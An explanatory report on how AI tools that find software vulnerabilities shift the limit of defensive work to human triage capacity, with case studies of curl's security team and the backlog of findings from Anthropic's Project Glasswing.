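# Human review capacity as the limit on AI-accelerated defense

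## How AI moves the delay in defensive work to human reviewers

Security teams try to find and repair software flaws before attackers exploit them. Finding flaws used to be the slow part, because a skilled person could spend weeks reading the code of one large program. AI systems now do much of that reading and return possible flaws faster than people can check them. Drug development has begun to change in a similar way, with AI tools proposing candidate medicines that regulators still have to assess one by one. In both fields, the overall pace increasingly depends on review capacity, the number of items that qualified people can check properly in a given time.

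### From finding to installation

Suppose an image viewer has a bug that makes it write past the end of the memory set aside for a picture when the file gives a false width. A researcher, or an AI tool the researcher runs, notices the pattern in the code. At this stage it is a finding, a possible flaw that nobody has confirmed. Someone then has to triage it, which means deciding whether it is real, how serious it is and what to do about it.

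A careful finder does some triage before reporting, and the maintainer does it again when the report arrives. (A maintainer is the person, often unpaid, who decides what goes into an open-source project; in a company, the vendor's security team has this job.) CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a guide from an organisation that passes reports between finders and vendors, assigns the checking and ranking of reports to the vendor and any coordinator, and gives the finder no duty at that stage. The recipient therefore has to do the whole check even when a careless report took its sender very little effort.

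The finder of a flaw normally follows coordinated disclosure, telling the maintainer privately and withholding the details from the public for a fixed period, often 90 days, so that a fix can come out before attackers learn of the flaw. According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), an authorised organisation, often the vendor itself, reserves a CVE identifier (a public number for a known vulnerability), typically when it accepts the report or confirms the flaw. It publishes the record later, usually with the fix. The maintainer writes, tests and releases that fix. Each machine running the image viewer then stays open to attack until its owner installs the new version.

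*AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists four triage tasks: verifying that an attacker could exploit the flaw, assessing its impact, removing duplicates and removing spurious claims. For the image viewer, checking whether an attacker could exploit the flaw means tracing whether a false width can reach the faulty line, since an earlier check may reject such files. If the report includes a reproducer (code or steps that trigger the flaw), the reviewer runs it. The reviewer also asks who could supply such a file, what they would gain, and whether somebody else has already reported the same flaw.

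Many findings are real bugs but not vulnerabilities, which are bugs an attacker can use to do harm. Linux kernel developers wrote in new documentation that most bugs sent to their security team are ordinary ones, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* (2026). Telling the difference can require a lot of context. In a case from Contrast Security's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners*, an AI scanner rated a database query as critical because the program inserted text into it, a common way for attackers to inject commands. An engineer read the code and saw that the inserted text was a constant that no user could alter. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, writes in his slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) that assessing a report takes "hours to days per issue", and that the fix is usually quick once someone has confirmed the problem.

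An AI system can take part at any of these stages, and its effect on the delay depends on what it has permission to do. A bounded tool returns an answer, a ranking or a draft and takes no action of its own. Examples are a scanner that lists findings and a model that drafts a patch for a maintainer to read. Autonomy is permission to take consequential actions, such as merging the patch or installing it on a live server, without a person approving each one. The same model can serve in either role. Autonomy shortens the wait by removing the human step, which remains with a bounded tool however fast it runs. Contrast Security argues against autonomous patching because, when many findings are false, automatic fixes alter working code and break features that customers use.

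### Why faster finding gives limited gains

In 1967 the computer scientist Gene Amdahl gave an argument about computers that applies equally well to this sequence of stages. If a tool speeds up only one part of a job, the remaining part limits the gain. Let *p* be the share of the original time that the tool affects and *s* the factor by which it speeds up that share. Then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

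Suppose finding a flaw takes 40 hours and the human work on it takes another 10. The total is 50 hours and *p* is 0.8. A tool that finds flaws 100 times faster cuts the 40 hours to 24 minutes, so the total falls to 10.4 hours and the whole job is about 4.8 times faster. Even a tool that found flaws instantly would make the job only 5 times faster, because the 10 hours of human work would remain.

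Reducing the human work makes a larger proportional difference once the tool is in use. Without the tool, halving that work would have cut the total from 50 hours to 45. With the tool, it cuts the total from 10.4 hours to 5.4 and nearly doubles the overall speed-up, to about 9.3 times.

Amdahl's law, as applied here, describes the handling of a single flaw from start to end. In practice, people keep running a fast scanner on more code, and the findings pile up for the same reviewers.

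### When reports arrive faster than people can review them

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, describes what happens next. In its simplest model, reports arrive at random at an average rate *λ* and one team handles them in order of arrival at an average rate *μ*. Review times vary at random too. As long as *λ* is smaller than *μ*, the mean time that a report spends in the system, waiting and review together, is 1/(*μ* − *λ*). For a team that can review 10 reports a day, the formula gives these values:

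| Reports arriving per day | Mean time from arrival to decision |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days |
| 8 | 0.5 days |
| 9.5 | 2 days |
| 9.9 | 10 days |
| 12 | no stable average; the backlog grows by 2 a day |

Increasing arrivals from 8 to 9.5 a day adds less than a fifth to the work but quadruples the delay, because a team with little slack cannot catch up after a busy day before the next one comes. Small increases in capacity also have a large effect near the limit. At 9.5 arrivals a day, raising capacity from 10 to 11 cuts the mean time from two days to two-thirds of a day. When arrivals exceed capacity, the backlog keeps growing and the delay has no stable average. At 12 arrivals a day and a capacity of 10, the backlog reaches 180 reports after 90 days, and a new report waits about 18 days before anyone opens it.

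Unlike the model, real teams work in parallel, take some reports out of turn, and can recruit. But arrival rates have certainly risen, which is the danger the model describes. Willy Tarreau, who works on the Linux kernel's security list, said in a comment quoted by Simon Willison (2026) that the list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier and roughly 10 a week during 2025. In early 2026 it received 5 to 10 a day. Most of these were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers.

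Overload may also make the reviewing worse. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models triage whose quality falls once the load exceeds capacity, so that dangerous flaws wait behind trivial ones. In the simulations, the backlog grew rapidly after that point. Faghani assumed the strength of this effect, so the result illustrates a mechanism but is not a measurement. The model probably understates the problem because it counts only "actionable" findings as load on triage, although reviewers also have to read the other findings to discover that they are not actionable.

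A team with fixed capacity can still choose what to read first. Stucke (2026), in *Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem*, estimated from issue-tracker records that taking severe items first would cut the wait for critical ones by 227 days at Apache and 59 days at Mozilla, two large open-source organisations. Less severe items would then wait longer, and somebody would first have to judge each item's severity, which is already part of triage.

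Some evidence points the other way. Mosk studied Project Glasswing, in which the AI company Anthropic gave a group of large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws. These firms more than doubled their published vulnerabilities relative to Chinese firms without access, yet they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Mosk could rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Large, well-staffed vendors can apparently absorb a good deal of extra work. But the measurement covers only flaws that vendors fixed and disclosed, not findings still awaiting review. Mosk acknowledges this, noting that Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of them undisclosed when Anthropic gave the figure.

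### False reports, duplicates and the cost of checking

Reviewers have to review a report to learn that it is worthless, so false reports use the same capacity as real ones. Suppose a team can review 10 reports a day and receives 12. If three of the 12 are false and three more repeat reports that the team already has, only six contain anything new. If only those six arrived each day, the mean time from a report's arrival to the end of its review would be a quarter of a day. Because the team has to review all 12, the backlog keeps growing, by two reports a day.

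Reviewers can quickly close reports that are obvious nonsense, but Casey Ellis, who helped to build the triage queues at the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd, argues in *Needle problem?* (2026) that plausible ones take a skilled person an hour to disprove. Reviewers can't simply become stricter, because checking a false report wastes an hour, while dismissing a true one leaves the vulnerability in place and may drive away the researcher who found it. Clear writing used to help reviewers guess which reports deserved their time, but Ding and colleagues point out that language models have weakened that signal by letting anyone produce a report that looks careful.

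Ellis relays figures from a conference talk about Microsoft's report queue. Submissions had risen tenfold to around 10,000 a month. The share with nothing to fix peaked at 42% and then fell to 24%, but engineers needed at least an hour to establish that a reported problem did not exist. Even at 24%, engineers would spend at least 2,400 hours a month ruling out 2,400 empty reports, which is full-time work for about 15 people.

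Duplicate reports waste reviewers' time even when every copy is correct. When many people run similar tools on the same code, they find the same bugs. According to Slashdot, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote in May 2026 that "enormous duplication" had made the kernel's security list almost unmanageable. People on the list spent their time forwarding reports or replying that the bug had been fixed weeks earlier. Closing a duplicate usually takes less time than judging a new finding, but someone first has to recognise it as a duplicate.

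Stenberg's October 2026 slides used figures from Contrast Security to show how much this checking can cost. The company's staff ran a basic scan of a 1.8-million-line business application with the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. The scan took seven hours, cost $315 in fees and returned 3,560 findings, 1,000 of them rated high-severity. Reading them all at 30 minutes each would take 1,780 hours, close to a year of one engineer's work. At $72 an hour, the labour would cost about $128,000, roughly 400 times the price of the scan, excluding any repairs.

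Contrast Security has an interest in making AI scans look expensive, because it is a security vendor and its article recommends monitoring software while it runs over relying on such scans alone. The $128,000 is also an estimate, since nobody reviewed all 3,560 findings, and the company concedes that many were not worth the time. The costs also depend on the type of scan. On a smaller application, the basic scan produced 36 findings for $3, while the same model with a set of specialised agents produced 8 for $50. The company estimated that using these agents on the large application would cost between $65,000 and $150,000 in all, mostly in computing fees. The example is good evidence that a cheap scan can create expensive work, but it doesn't reliably show how much more the work costs than the scan.

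### Do attackers face the same limit?

If defenders can now easily gain insight into flaws, attackers presumably can too. Filippo Valsorda, who formerly led the security team of the programming language Go, considers the consequences in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (June 2026). He used to tell new team members to answer every vulnerability report promptly, because reporters offered scarce insight into the code and kept quiet until a fix was ready, and the team needed both. He now thinks that neither is worth much, because maintainers can run a language model on their own code and get similar results, and so can attackers, who no longer need to read a published report. The ability to tell which findings are real is still scarce, and outside reporters can't help with that unless the maintainers already trust them. Valsorda had recently thought that curl's month-long pause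 in accepting reports went too far, but he could no longer find an argument against it.

The premise was not yet fully true in the spring of 2026, because access to the strongest model was restricted. Mosk cites tests in which that model clearly outperformed the public ones. Valsorda allowed for this gap in a footnote and expected open models to close it within one to three months.

The weakest step in Valsorda's argument is the suggestion that attackers "probably" have the same triage bottleneck as defenders. Attackers do have to sort good findings from bad, but they can stop once they find one that works. As the security vendor ObjectSecurity argues in *attackers need one vulnerability*, an attacker can discard a thousand failed ideas and keep searching for one way in, while a defender has to deal with every credible finding. Suppose that 1% of the 3,560 findings in the scan above were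 usable in an attack. An attacker checking them in random order would need about 100 tries on average to find a usable one, or 50 hours at half an hour each. The defender would need 1,780 hours to check them all and be sure of catching every usable one.

Attackers and defenders also check their work differently. An attacker can test an exploit on a private copy of the program, and if it succeeds, the attacker knows it works. A defender can't conclude from a failed exploit that the program is safe, because a more skilful attempt might succeed. Defenders also have to write a patch and keep users' systems running, which attackers don't.

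A flaw is useful to attackers only if they can reach it, the exploit works reliably, and enough targets run the affected version. Most flaws fail at least one of these conditions. Recorded Future's *AI Hype vs. Reality* counted nearly 50,000 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025 and identified only 446 under active exploitation. Mosk likewise finds that about 1% are known to be exploited within two or three months of publication. Some attacks go unnoticed, so the true share is higher. But a low share gives a defender with a full queue only limited relief, because nobody can confidently predict which few hundred flaws attackers will choose.

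## curl: a small security team and a rising number of AI-written reports

curl is a free program that transfers data over the internet, and other software can use the same code through its library, libcurl. It runs in phones, cars, televisions and games consoles. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, counts more than twenty billion installations and 176,000 lines of code. A flaw in that code can expose a very large number of machines, yet in September 2025 only seven people decided which reported flaws were real.

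These seven formed the curl security team. Membership is unpaid and by invitation (Stenberg, *The 2026 curl team*, 2026). Candidates need an established record in the project and excellent knowledge of network protocols, and some decline, so the team cannot grow quickly. The same people also steer the project, so time spent on security reports leaves less for other work on curl. One member stepped down in October 2026, leaving six, according to Stenberg's newsletter, *Daniel's week* (October 16, 2026). Stenberg works on curl full time, typically for 50 hours a week (*The Pressure*, 2026).

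Nearly all the figures on this case come from Stenberg. Outsiders can check many of the judgements behind them because the team publishes every report it has dealt with, including the ones it rejects.

### How the team assesses a report

*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how curl handled security reports before their number rose sharply. Three or four reports a week arrived through HackerOne, a website where companies and projects receive vulnerability reports in private. Someone on the team usually replied within an hour. Several members then examined the claim, ran any reproducer and questioned the reporter, which could take a few hours to several days. They dismissed most reports, moved the ordinary bugs to curl's public bug tracker and confirmed a small fraction as vulnerabilities.

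A confirmed report required further work. The team and the reporter agreed on one of four severity levels (LOW, MEDIUM, HIGH or CRITICAL) and wrote a patch. The team then prepared an advisory that listed the affected versions and identified the change that introduced the flaw. curl is allowed to issue its own CVE identifiers, and the team published each one with the release that contained the fix, normally within eight weeks.

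Most confirmed vulnerabilities in curl are minor. Under curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, LOW means the flaw is very hard or unlikely to trigger, for example because it depends on a rarely used option. Of the about eighty vulnerabilities the team confirmed over roughly five years, Stenberg counted only two above MEDIUM, but the team still had to write an advisory for each of the others.

### False reports, 2025 to January 2026

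The share of reports that described a real vulnerability fell sharply during 2025. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a conference talk in which Stenberg estimated that it had dropped from one in six to one in 20 or 30. The team therefore had to read three to five times as many reports to find each vulnerability.

One report from May 2025 shows why these took so long to reject. The sender claimed to have found an exploit in how curl handles HTTP/3, a recent version of the web's transfer protocol. The report included a proof of concept, a description of the test machine and output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a program while it runs. Reviewers normally take such output as a sign that the sender has made the program fail. But the function the report centred on did not exist in curl, and the debugger session was made up. Stenberg notes in his October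 slides that the crash and the memory values were invented too. He told the conference that he had wasted far too much time on the report, partly from inexperience.

The project tried several ways to discourage such reports. It added a question to the submission form asking whether the reporter had used AI. Three or four people said they had, and then reporters stopped admitting it. Banning offenders did little, because anyone could open a new account the next day. Public shaming reduced the number of reports somewhat. Brockmeier also describes Stenberg's theory that people were reporting for the money. The project's bug bounty offered from $500 for a minor vulnerability to $10,000 for a critical one, so a false report that took almost no effort to send had a small chance of a large reward.

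curl ended the payments at the close of January 2026. Whether this worked is hard to tell. On February 4 Stenberg wrote that early data suggested little difference, but later that month, in *curl security moves again* (2026), he reported that the flow had fallen substantially. The project had moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, a site for hosting and discussing code, when it ended the bounty. He acknowledged that the move might explain part of the fall, and that some senders might simply not have found the new address yet.

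### Accurate reports in large numbers, March to October 2026

GitHub worked poorly for handling private reports. It emailed their full text, and the team could neither exchange private comments nor publish rejected reports. On March 1 curl returned to HackerOne, still without a bounty. More reports arrived than before, but this time most were accurate.

By April the confirmation rate was 15 to 16%, equal to or slightly above the 2024 level, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026). Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, which was itself more than double the rate of earlier years. At a similar confirmation rate, more than four times as many reports means more than four times as many vulnerabilities to fix and document. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg they saw the same trend.

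Reporters returned even though they had no prospect of being paid, which is evidence that money was not the main attraction. The quality of reports most likely improved because AI tools got better, since nearly every report now showed signs of AI use, and reporters could ask a model to build and run a reproducer before sending anything.

Stenberg also writes in his slides that better reports take longer to assess. A reviewer can quickly reject a report about a nonexistent function by searching for it, but if the function exists and misbehaves, the reviewer has to go through the full triage. About 43% of the reports in 2026 described ordinary bugs, and with confirmed vulnerabilities included, well over half pointed to a real problem.

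The way reports are written adds to the time it takes to review them. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) complains that every report is now hundreds of lines long and often repetitive. He does value the reproducers, which used to be difficult for reporters to produce and now take "a prompt or two". curl's policy is that reporters should explain the problem briefly in their own words.

### The Mythos scan

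In May 2026 curl received a report from Anthropic's Mythos, the model at the centre of Project Glasswing. The Linux Foundation had offered Stenberg access to the model, but after weeks of delay someone who already had access ran the scan for him. The report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities" in curl. The security team spent some hours on them and confirmed one, at severity LOW. Three were limitations that curl's documentation already described, and the team judged the fifth an ordinary bug. The report also listed about twenty other bugs not classed as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among them.

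Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been "primarily marketing". That was a reasonable reading of the curl result, but curl was an unusually hard test. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months, so the easier flaws were gone. The small yield is weak evidence of how the model would do on code that nobody had scanned before, and he acknowledged that it might do much better elsewhere.

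A later discovery also weakens his conclusion. In the autumn Anthropic reported a flaw in curl that the team rated HIGH, a level it had used only twice since 2021. curl could keep using memory after releasing it, and a skilled attacker with a good deal of luck could exploit this to run code on the victim's machine. The scan reported in May had found no memory-safety flaws, so either it missed this one or a developer introduced it later.

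### A pause, then a record

By late spring the reports were displacing other work. In *Daniel's week* for June 5, 2026, Stenberg apologized to contributors because security reports had kept him from reviewing their changes. The team then stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl summer of bliss*. It exempted customers with paid support contracts and postponed the next release by two weeks to leave time for any reports that came in during August.

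Stenberg judged the pause a success in *What the bliss taught us* (August 2026). The maintainers felt relieved within days and went back to reviewing changes and improving neglected parts of the code. The organisation that oversees CVE identifiers had warned them that its rules required an answer to some critical reports within 72 hours, but no such case arose and no emergency came to light. Stenberg expected a rush of saved-up reports in August, with many duplicates, but reports were still arriving slowly three weeks after the reopening, according to the August 23, 2026 newsletter.

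The relief lasted until the second week of September. Stenberg cleared the inbox that week, having confirmed thirteen vulnerabilities, and the next wave of reports arrived immediately, according to the September 13, 2026 newsletter. The pause had let the team recover but had not increased its capacity, so a new surge could fill the queue again.

Twenty confirmed vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release by September 18, and that day's newsletter (2026) announced that the team would bring the release forward by two weeks. The total was 22, including the one rated HIGH, when Stenberg (2026) published *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* on October 7. Two days later it reached 24, which the October 9, 2026 newsletter called a record for a single release cycle. The team published all 24 on October 14.

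In late May the project estimated that it would publish 55 vulnerabilities in 2026. It had published 45 by September 18, and the October release brought the total to 69. By December 5 another 19 were ready for the December 9 release, which would bring the year's total to 88, more than the team had confirmed in the five or so years up to September 2025.

Each of these also requires work after the fix. Maintainers copy security fixes by hand into older versions of curl that some customers still run, and the October release alone required 55 such patches. Stenberg remarked that the fix is usually quick once someone has confirmed a problem. That is probably true of the patch itself, but it leaves out this copying and the writing of advisories.

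### New rules in October

Shortly after the October release, reports began to arrive at about ten a day, up from three or four a week a year earlier. The surge lasted several days. According to the October 24, 2026 newsletter, Stenberg spent most of that week sorting, answering, fixing and dismissing reports. If each report took four hours of the team's time in total, ten a day would require 40 hours of work every day from six people.

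In response, Stenberg (2026) announced in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that from October 26 reporters should submit LOW and MEDIUM severity vulnerabilities as public GitHub issues. HIGH and CRITICAL reports stay private on HackerOne. Reporters who are unsure of the severity can still start on HackerOne, and the team will tell them where the report belongs.

A maintainer first marks each public report as awaiting assessment, and anyone may then comment on whether the problem is real and how serious it is. The maintainers rate the problem LOW or MEDIUM, or decide it is not a vulnerability, and they will reconsider if somebody makes a convincing objection. The CVE identifier is visible in curl's own repositories as soon as the team assigns it. However, the team sends the full record to the central CVE database only when the release with the fix comes out, which may be several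 weeks later (Stenberg, 2026, *Scrutinize our assessments*).

#### What openness gains and risks

Stenberg hopes that handling reports in public will let more people share the work, by helping to judge reports, write patches and trace when a flaw entered the code. He does not expect each report to take less work. Outsiders can also check a fix before the release. After every recent release, researchers had used AI tools to look for similar mistakes near the ones just fixed, and each mistake they found became another report. If they do this while the fix is still in progress, the maintainers can deal with the related flaws together. Reclassifying a report as an ordinary bug has also become easier, because the report is already where ordinary bugs are filed.

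The new procedure makes it easier for attackers to learn of flaws before users get the fix. Under the old procedure, the team also fixed LOW and MEDIUM flaws in public code, but it did not say that the changes were related to security, so an attacker had to notice a change and work out its significance. Now the description is public from the start, often with a reproducer, and users may wait weeks for the release that protects them. A company that relies on the CVE database for warnings will hear of the flaw later than an attacker who reads curl's issue tracker.

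Stenberg accepts that attackers gain a slightly longer opportunity and calls this unfortunate but unavoidable. The loss is smaller if Valsorda is right that attackers can find the same flaws with the same tools. Critics of the change also worried that somebody might mistake a serious flaw for a minor one and post it publicly. Stenberg considers this unlikely because researchers almost never understate what they have found, and over 90% of submissions in recent years quickly turned out to be below HIGH severity. His answer doesn't cover attacks that combine several minor flaws into a serious one, which his October slides mention. Still, a team that cannot keep up with its private queue also leaves flaws unfixed, and the tradeoff seems reasonable for minor flaws.

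#### Why the team cannot ignore AI reports

Stenberg writes that all of the hundreds of reports curl received in the months before October involved AI to some extent, and that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring. People who object to AI often tell him to ignore reports written with it, but that would have meant ignoring every report, and a real vulnerability endangers users whatever tool found it. Some of the maintainers also sell support for curl and have promised their customers secure releases.

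The team considered dismissing all LOW reports instead, which would have removed most of the workload. It decided against this because the CVE system allows appeals. If curl refuses an identifier for a genuine vulnerability, another organisation can issue one, and the maintainers will have to deal with it anyway. The team can still raise the standard for what counts as a vulnerability. Many recent reports describe combinations of options that no real application is likely to use, or failures so obvious that any developer would notice them at once. Stenberg wants to treat more of these as ordinary bugs, because issuing CVEs for them creates work for curl and for everyone who has to respond, without protecting any users.

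#### A limit on open pull requests

The last of the October rules limits each contributor to two open pull requests at a time, whether or not they use AI. A pull request is a proposed code change that a maintainer has to review before it enters the project. The number written with AI help had risen steeply within about a month. Some came with long generated explanations, and Stenberg suspected that their senders did not understand the changes. The limit makes people finish one piece of work before sending more and prevents a single person with a fast tool from filling the review queue.

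### Forty-five claimed vulnerabilities in one email

Stenberg decided that curl should join OSS Scanner, Anthropic's service for scanning important open-source projects and reporting what it finds, because Anthropic had found the HIGH flaw. Max Dymond, a member of the security team, applied at the end of October. On November 5 the project received an automated email disclosing 45 security vulnerabilities. Anthropic rated one of them MEDIUM and the rest LOW, and reported another 23 findings as ordinary bugs.

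Stenberg transferred the 45 to GitHub partly by script and partly by hand, over several days so that his colleagues would not face them all at once. He published the team's assessment on November 18 in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026). The table compares that assessment with the earlier reports of 2026. The last figure in the middle column is what remains after subtracting the two shares he gives.

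| curl team's verdict | Reports earlier in 2026 | OSS Scanner findings |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 15–16% | 5 of 45 (11%) |
| Ordinary bug | about 43% | 36 of 45 (80%) |
| Neither | about 41% | 4 of 45 (9%) |

The scanner was much better at finding real faults than at judging whether they mattered for security. Its accuracy was 91% if every genuine bug counts as a success, but the team's confirmation rate for vulnerabilities was 11%. Part of the gap comes from the team's stricter standard, since some of the 36 bugs might have been rated LOW earlier in the year. All five confirmed vulnerabilities were rated LOW, including one that Anthropic's analysis had rated MEDIUM.

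One of the four remaining findings reported curl's correct behaviour as a flaw. Applying the recommended change without checking it would have introduced the vulnerability the finding described.

Many of the findings came with suggested patches. A few patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through the long report and write the fix. Eleven of the reported bugs were still open on November 18. Stenberg said that users had never run into most of these problems, and that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial.

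The label on a finding greatly affects how maintainers must handle it. In September, the security company Aisle sent curl 160 problems found by its AI-assisted scans, labeled as ordinary bugs and often accompanied by patches. According to the September 25, 2026 newsletter, the maintainers chose which ones to fix and in what order, with no deadline. They did not have that freedom with the 45 claimed vulnerabilities, because any of them could have been dangerous and someone had to check.

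In the first week of December, OSS Scanner delivered 25 more findings, all rated LOW. The team put off assessing them until after the December 9 release, according to the December 5, 2026 newsletter.

### More contributors, with every change still approved by hand

By November 21, curl had merged code from more than 200 people in 2026, a record for one year, according to that day's newsletter (2026). Only fourteen people had contributed ten or more changes during the year, and five of them were newcomers. Stenberg thinks AI explains much of the increase, because it gives people the help and confidence to take part. The public reports also contribute, since they give newcomers plenty of suitable problems to fix, and several volunteers have taken up issues and submitted patches.

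More people now propose changes to curl, but the team that assesses security reports shrank by one during the autumn. Stenberg spends more time than he used to reviewing and commenting on pull requests. He considers this a good investment because some newcomers may become long-term members of the development team. For now, part of the review work has shifted from security reports to pull requests.

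AI tools help with that review too. curl uses bots from GitHub Copilot and Augment Code to comment on pull requests, and Stenberg says they regularly catch mistakes that would otherwise have entered the code. The maintainers still review and approve every contribution themselves.

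## Project Glasswing: thousands of findings waiting for human triage

In November, Anthropic emailed curl 45 findings that no person had checked. The company's models had produced far more findings than its reviewers could get through, and it had begun to offer unreviewed reports to projects willing to check them themselves. Anthropic publishes counts for each stage of this work, so readers can see the shortage of reviewers at Anthropic as well as among maintainers.

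Project Glasswing began on April 7, 2026. Its partners, about 50 organisations by late May, use Anthropic's strongest models to scan their own software. In October, Anthropic merged the programme with another for security professionals and set up three levels of access, Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. By then the programme had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Outsiders can't track most of these, since a partner can patch its own product without publishing the finding. They can measure only the part of the programme in which Anthropic scans open-source software itself, as Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing*.

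### How a candidate becomes a patch

Anthropic uses the term "candidate" for each distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that a model produces, before anyone has reviewed it. According to its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), the company passes candidates, the most serious first, to one of six outside security research firms. The firm reproduces the problem, decides whether it is a real bug and assigns its own severity rating. After a check for existing fixes, the maintainer receives a written report, triages it again and, if all goes well, releases a patch. Under the policy in force during 2026, Anthropic normally keeps the details private for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner.

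Anthropic sends some findings straight to maintainers without going through the firms. In May it said it did this when maintainers asked, but by November it described such requests as only one of the reasons.

Anthropic also keeps a public ledger with an entry for each finding it has reported or plans to report. At first, an entry shows little more than a hash, a string of characters that a program computes from the finding's details. The hash does not reveal the flaw, but anyone can use it later to check that Anthropic has not altered the details. The affected project's name appears once the disclosure period ends.

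The table compares the November 2 dashboard with the May 22 counts from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*.

| Stage | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by the outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| – after the firms' check | 467 | 1,862 |
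| – directly, without that check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by the maintainer | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The November column lists 6,009 confirmed findings and 5,087 findings that maintainers received, but most of the 5,087 never went through the firms. Only 1,862 of the confirmed findings had reached maintainers by that route, which leaves 4,147. Some of those are duplicates or bugs that nobody will fix, and maintainers may have received others directly. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the rest are real bugs that it has not had the capacity to report. Part of this delay is deliberate, because its teams consider how many reports a maintainer already has before sending more.

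Maintainers have also fallen behind. They had acknowledged 91% of the reports by May 22 but only 71% by November 2, and reports without a known patch grew from 1,499 to 4,458. Some of the November reports were only days old. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports that several maintainers said they were severely short of capacity, and that some asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

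### The unreviewed backlog

On November 2, the firms had yet to review 31,590 of the 37,966 candidates, or 83%. The backlog had grown by half since May, when it was 21,119, and nearly all of that growth came after August. The late August counts come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) and Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). The early October counts are rounded and come from Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

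| Period in 2026 | Increase in candidates | Increase in reviewed findings |
|---|---|---|
| May 22 to August 26 | 3,134 | 3,108 |
| August 26 to early October | about 3,000 | about 1,000 |
| Early October to November 2 | about 9,000 | about 400 |

Over the summer, the firms reviewed almost exactly as many findings as the models added. In October, the models added more than twenty findings for each one the firms reviewed, because the models were producing them much faster and the firms were reviewing fewer. By then Anthropic was sending out more findings unreviewed, which may explain part of the drop in reviews.

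In June the security company VulnCheck estimated that the backlog would take about 2.4 years to clear. Even if the models found nothing more, the November backlog would take more than three years to clear at the average pace of review since May, and six or seven years at October's pace.

Those estimates somewhat overstate the danger, because the firms review the serious candidates first. In May, Claude had rated 6,202 of the 23,019 candidates high or critical. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of those, nearly all the candidates they had reviewed by then. About 4,450 were still waiting, far fewer than the full backlog of 21,119 but more than twice the number reviewed.

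While a finding waits, somebody else may discover the same flaw. Garrity of VulnCheck found 18 cases in the ledger in which the maintainer had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it. An attacker could also find a flaw first. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the 90-day disclosure period to 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for the rest, starting in 2027. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, attributes the change to the growing chance that AI tools will rediscover a flaw. The new deadlines put more pressure on maintainers but don't speed up Anthropic's own checking.

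### What the 94.2% confirmation rate includes

Anthropic's "true positive rate" is the share of reviewed findings that the outside firms judged to be real bugs. It includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for instance because the faulty code is hard to reach or the project never promised to be safe against that kind of misuse. Anthropic says it relies on the firms' verdicts because the maintainers' verdicts come much later, and it recommends the number of patches as a more reliable measure of impact.

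The rate describes only the 17% of candidates that the firms have reviewed. They did not choose these at random, so the rate for the other 83% could be higher or lower. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* warned early on that nobody can tell whether the published examples are typical without knowing the rate of false alarms in the unfiltered output. It noted that similar models that catch nearly every real bug also report convincing vulnerabilities in correct code.

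A maintainer's own confirmation rate can be far lower, because many real bugs are not vulnerabilities. *OSS Scanner* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a member of the wolfSSL cryptography library project as saying that all but two of the 74 reports it received from Anthropic were valid and that five became CVEs. The confirmation rate was 97% if every valid report counts and 7% if only CVEs count. For curl's 45 findings, the two rates were 91% and 11%. The higher rate shows how often the model found something true about the code, but the lower one matters more to a security team planning its week, because the team has to read every report and only a few lead to an advisory.

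The model's severity ratings are less reliable than its claims that a bug exists. Of the 1,752 candidates rated high or critical that reviewers had checked by May, 1,587 were real but only 1,094, or 62%, deserved the rating. In September, Garrity compared the findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Maintainers had rated only a small part of the total, so the gap may differ for the rest. Inflated ratings are still a problem because teams use severity to decide what to read first.

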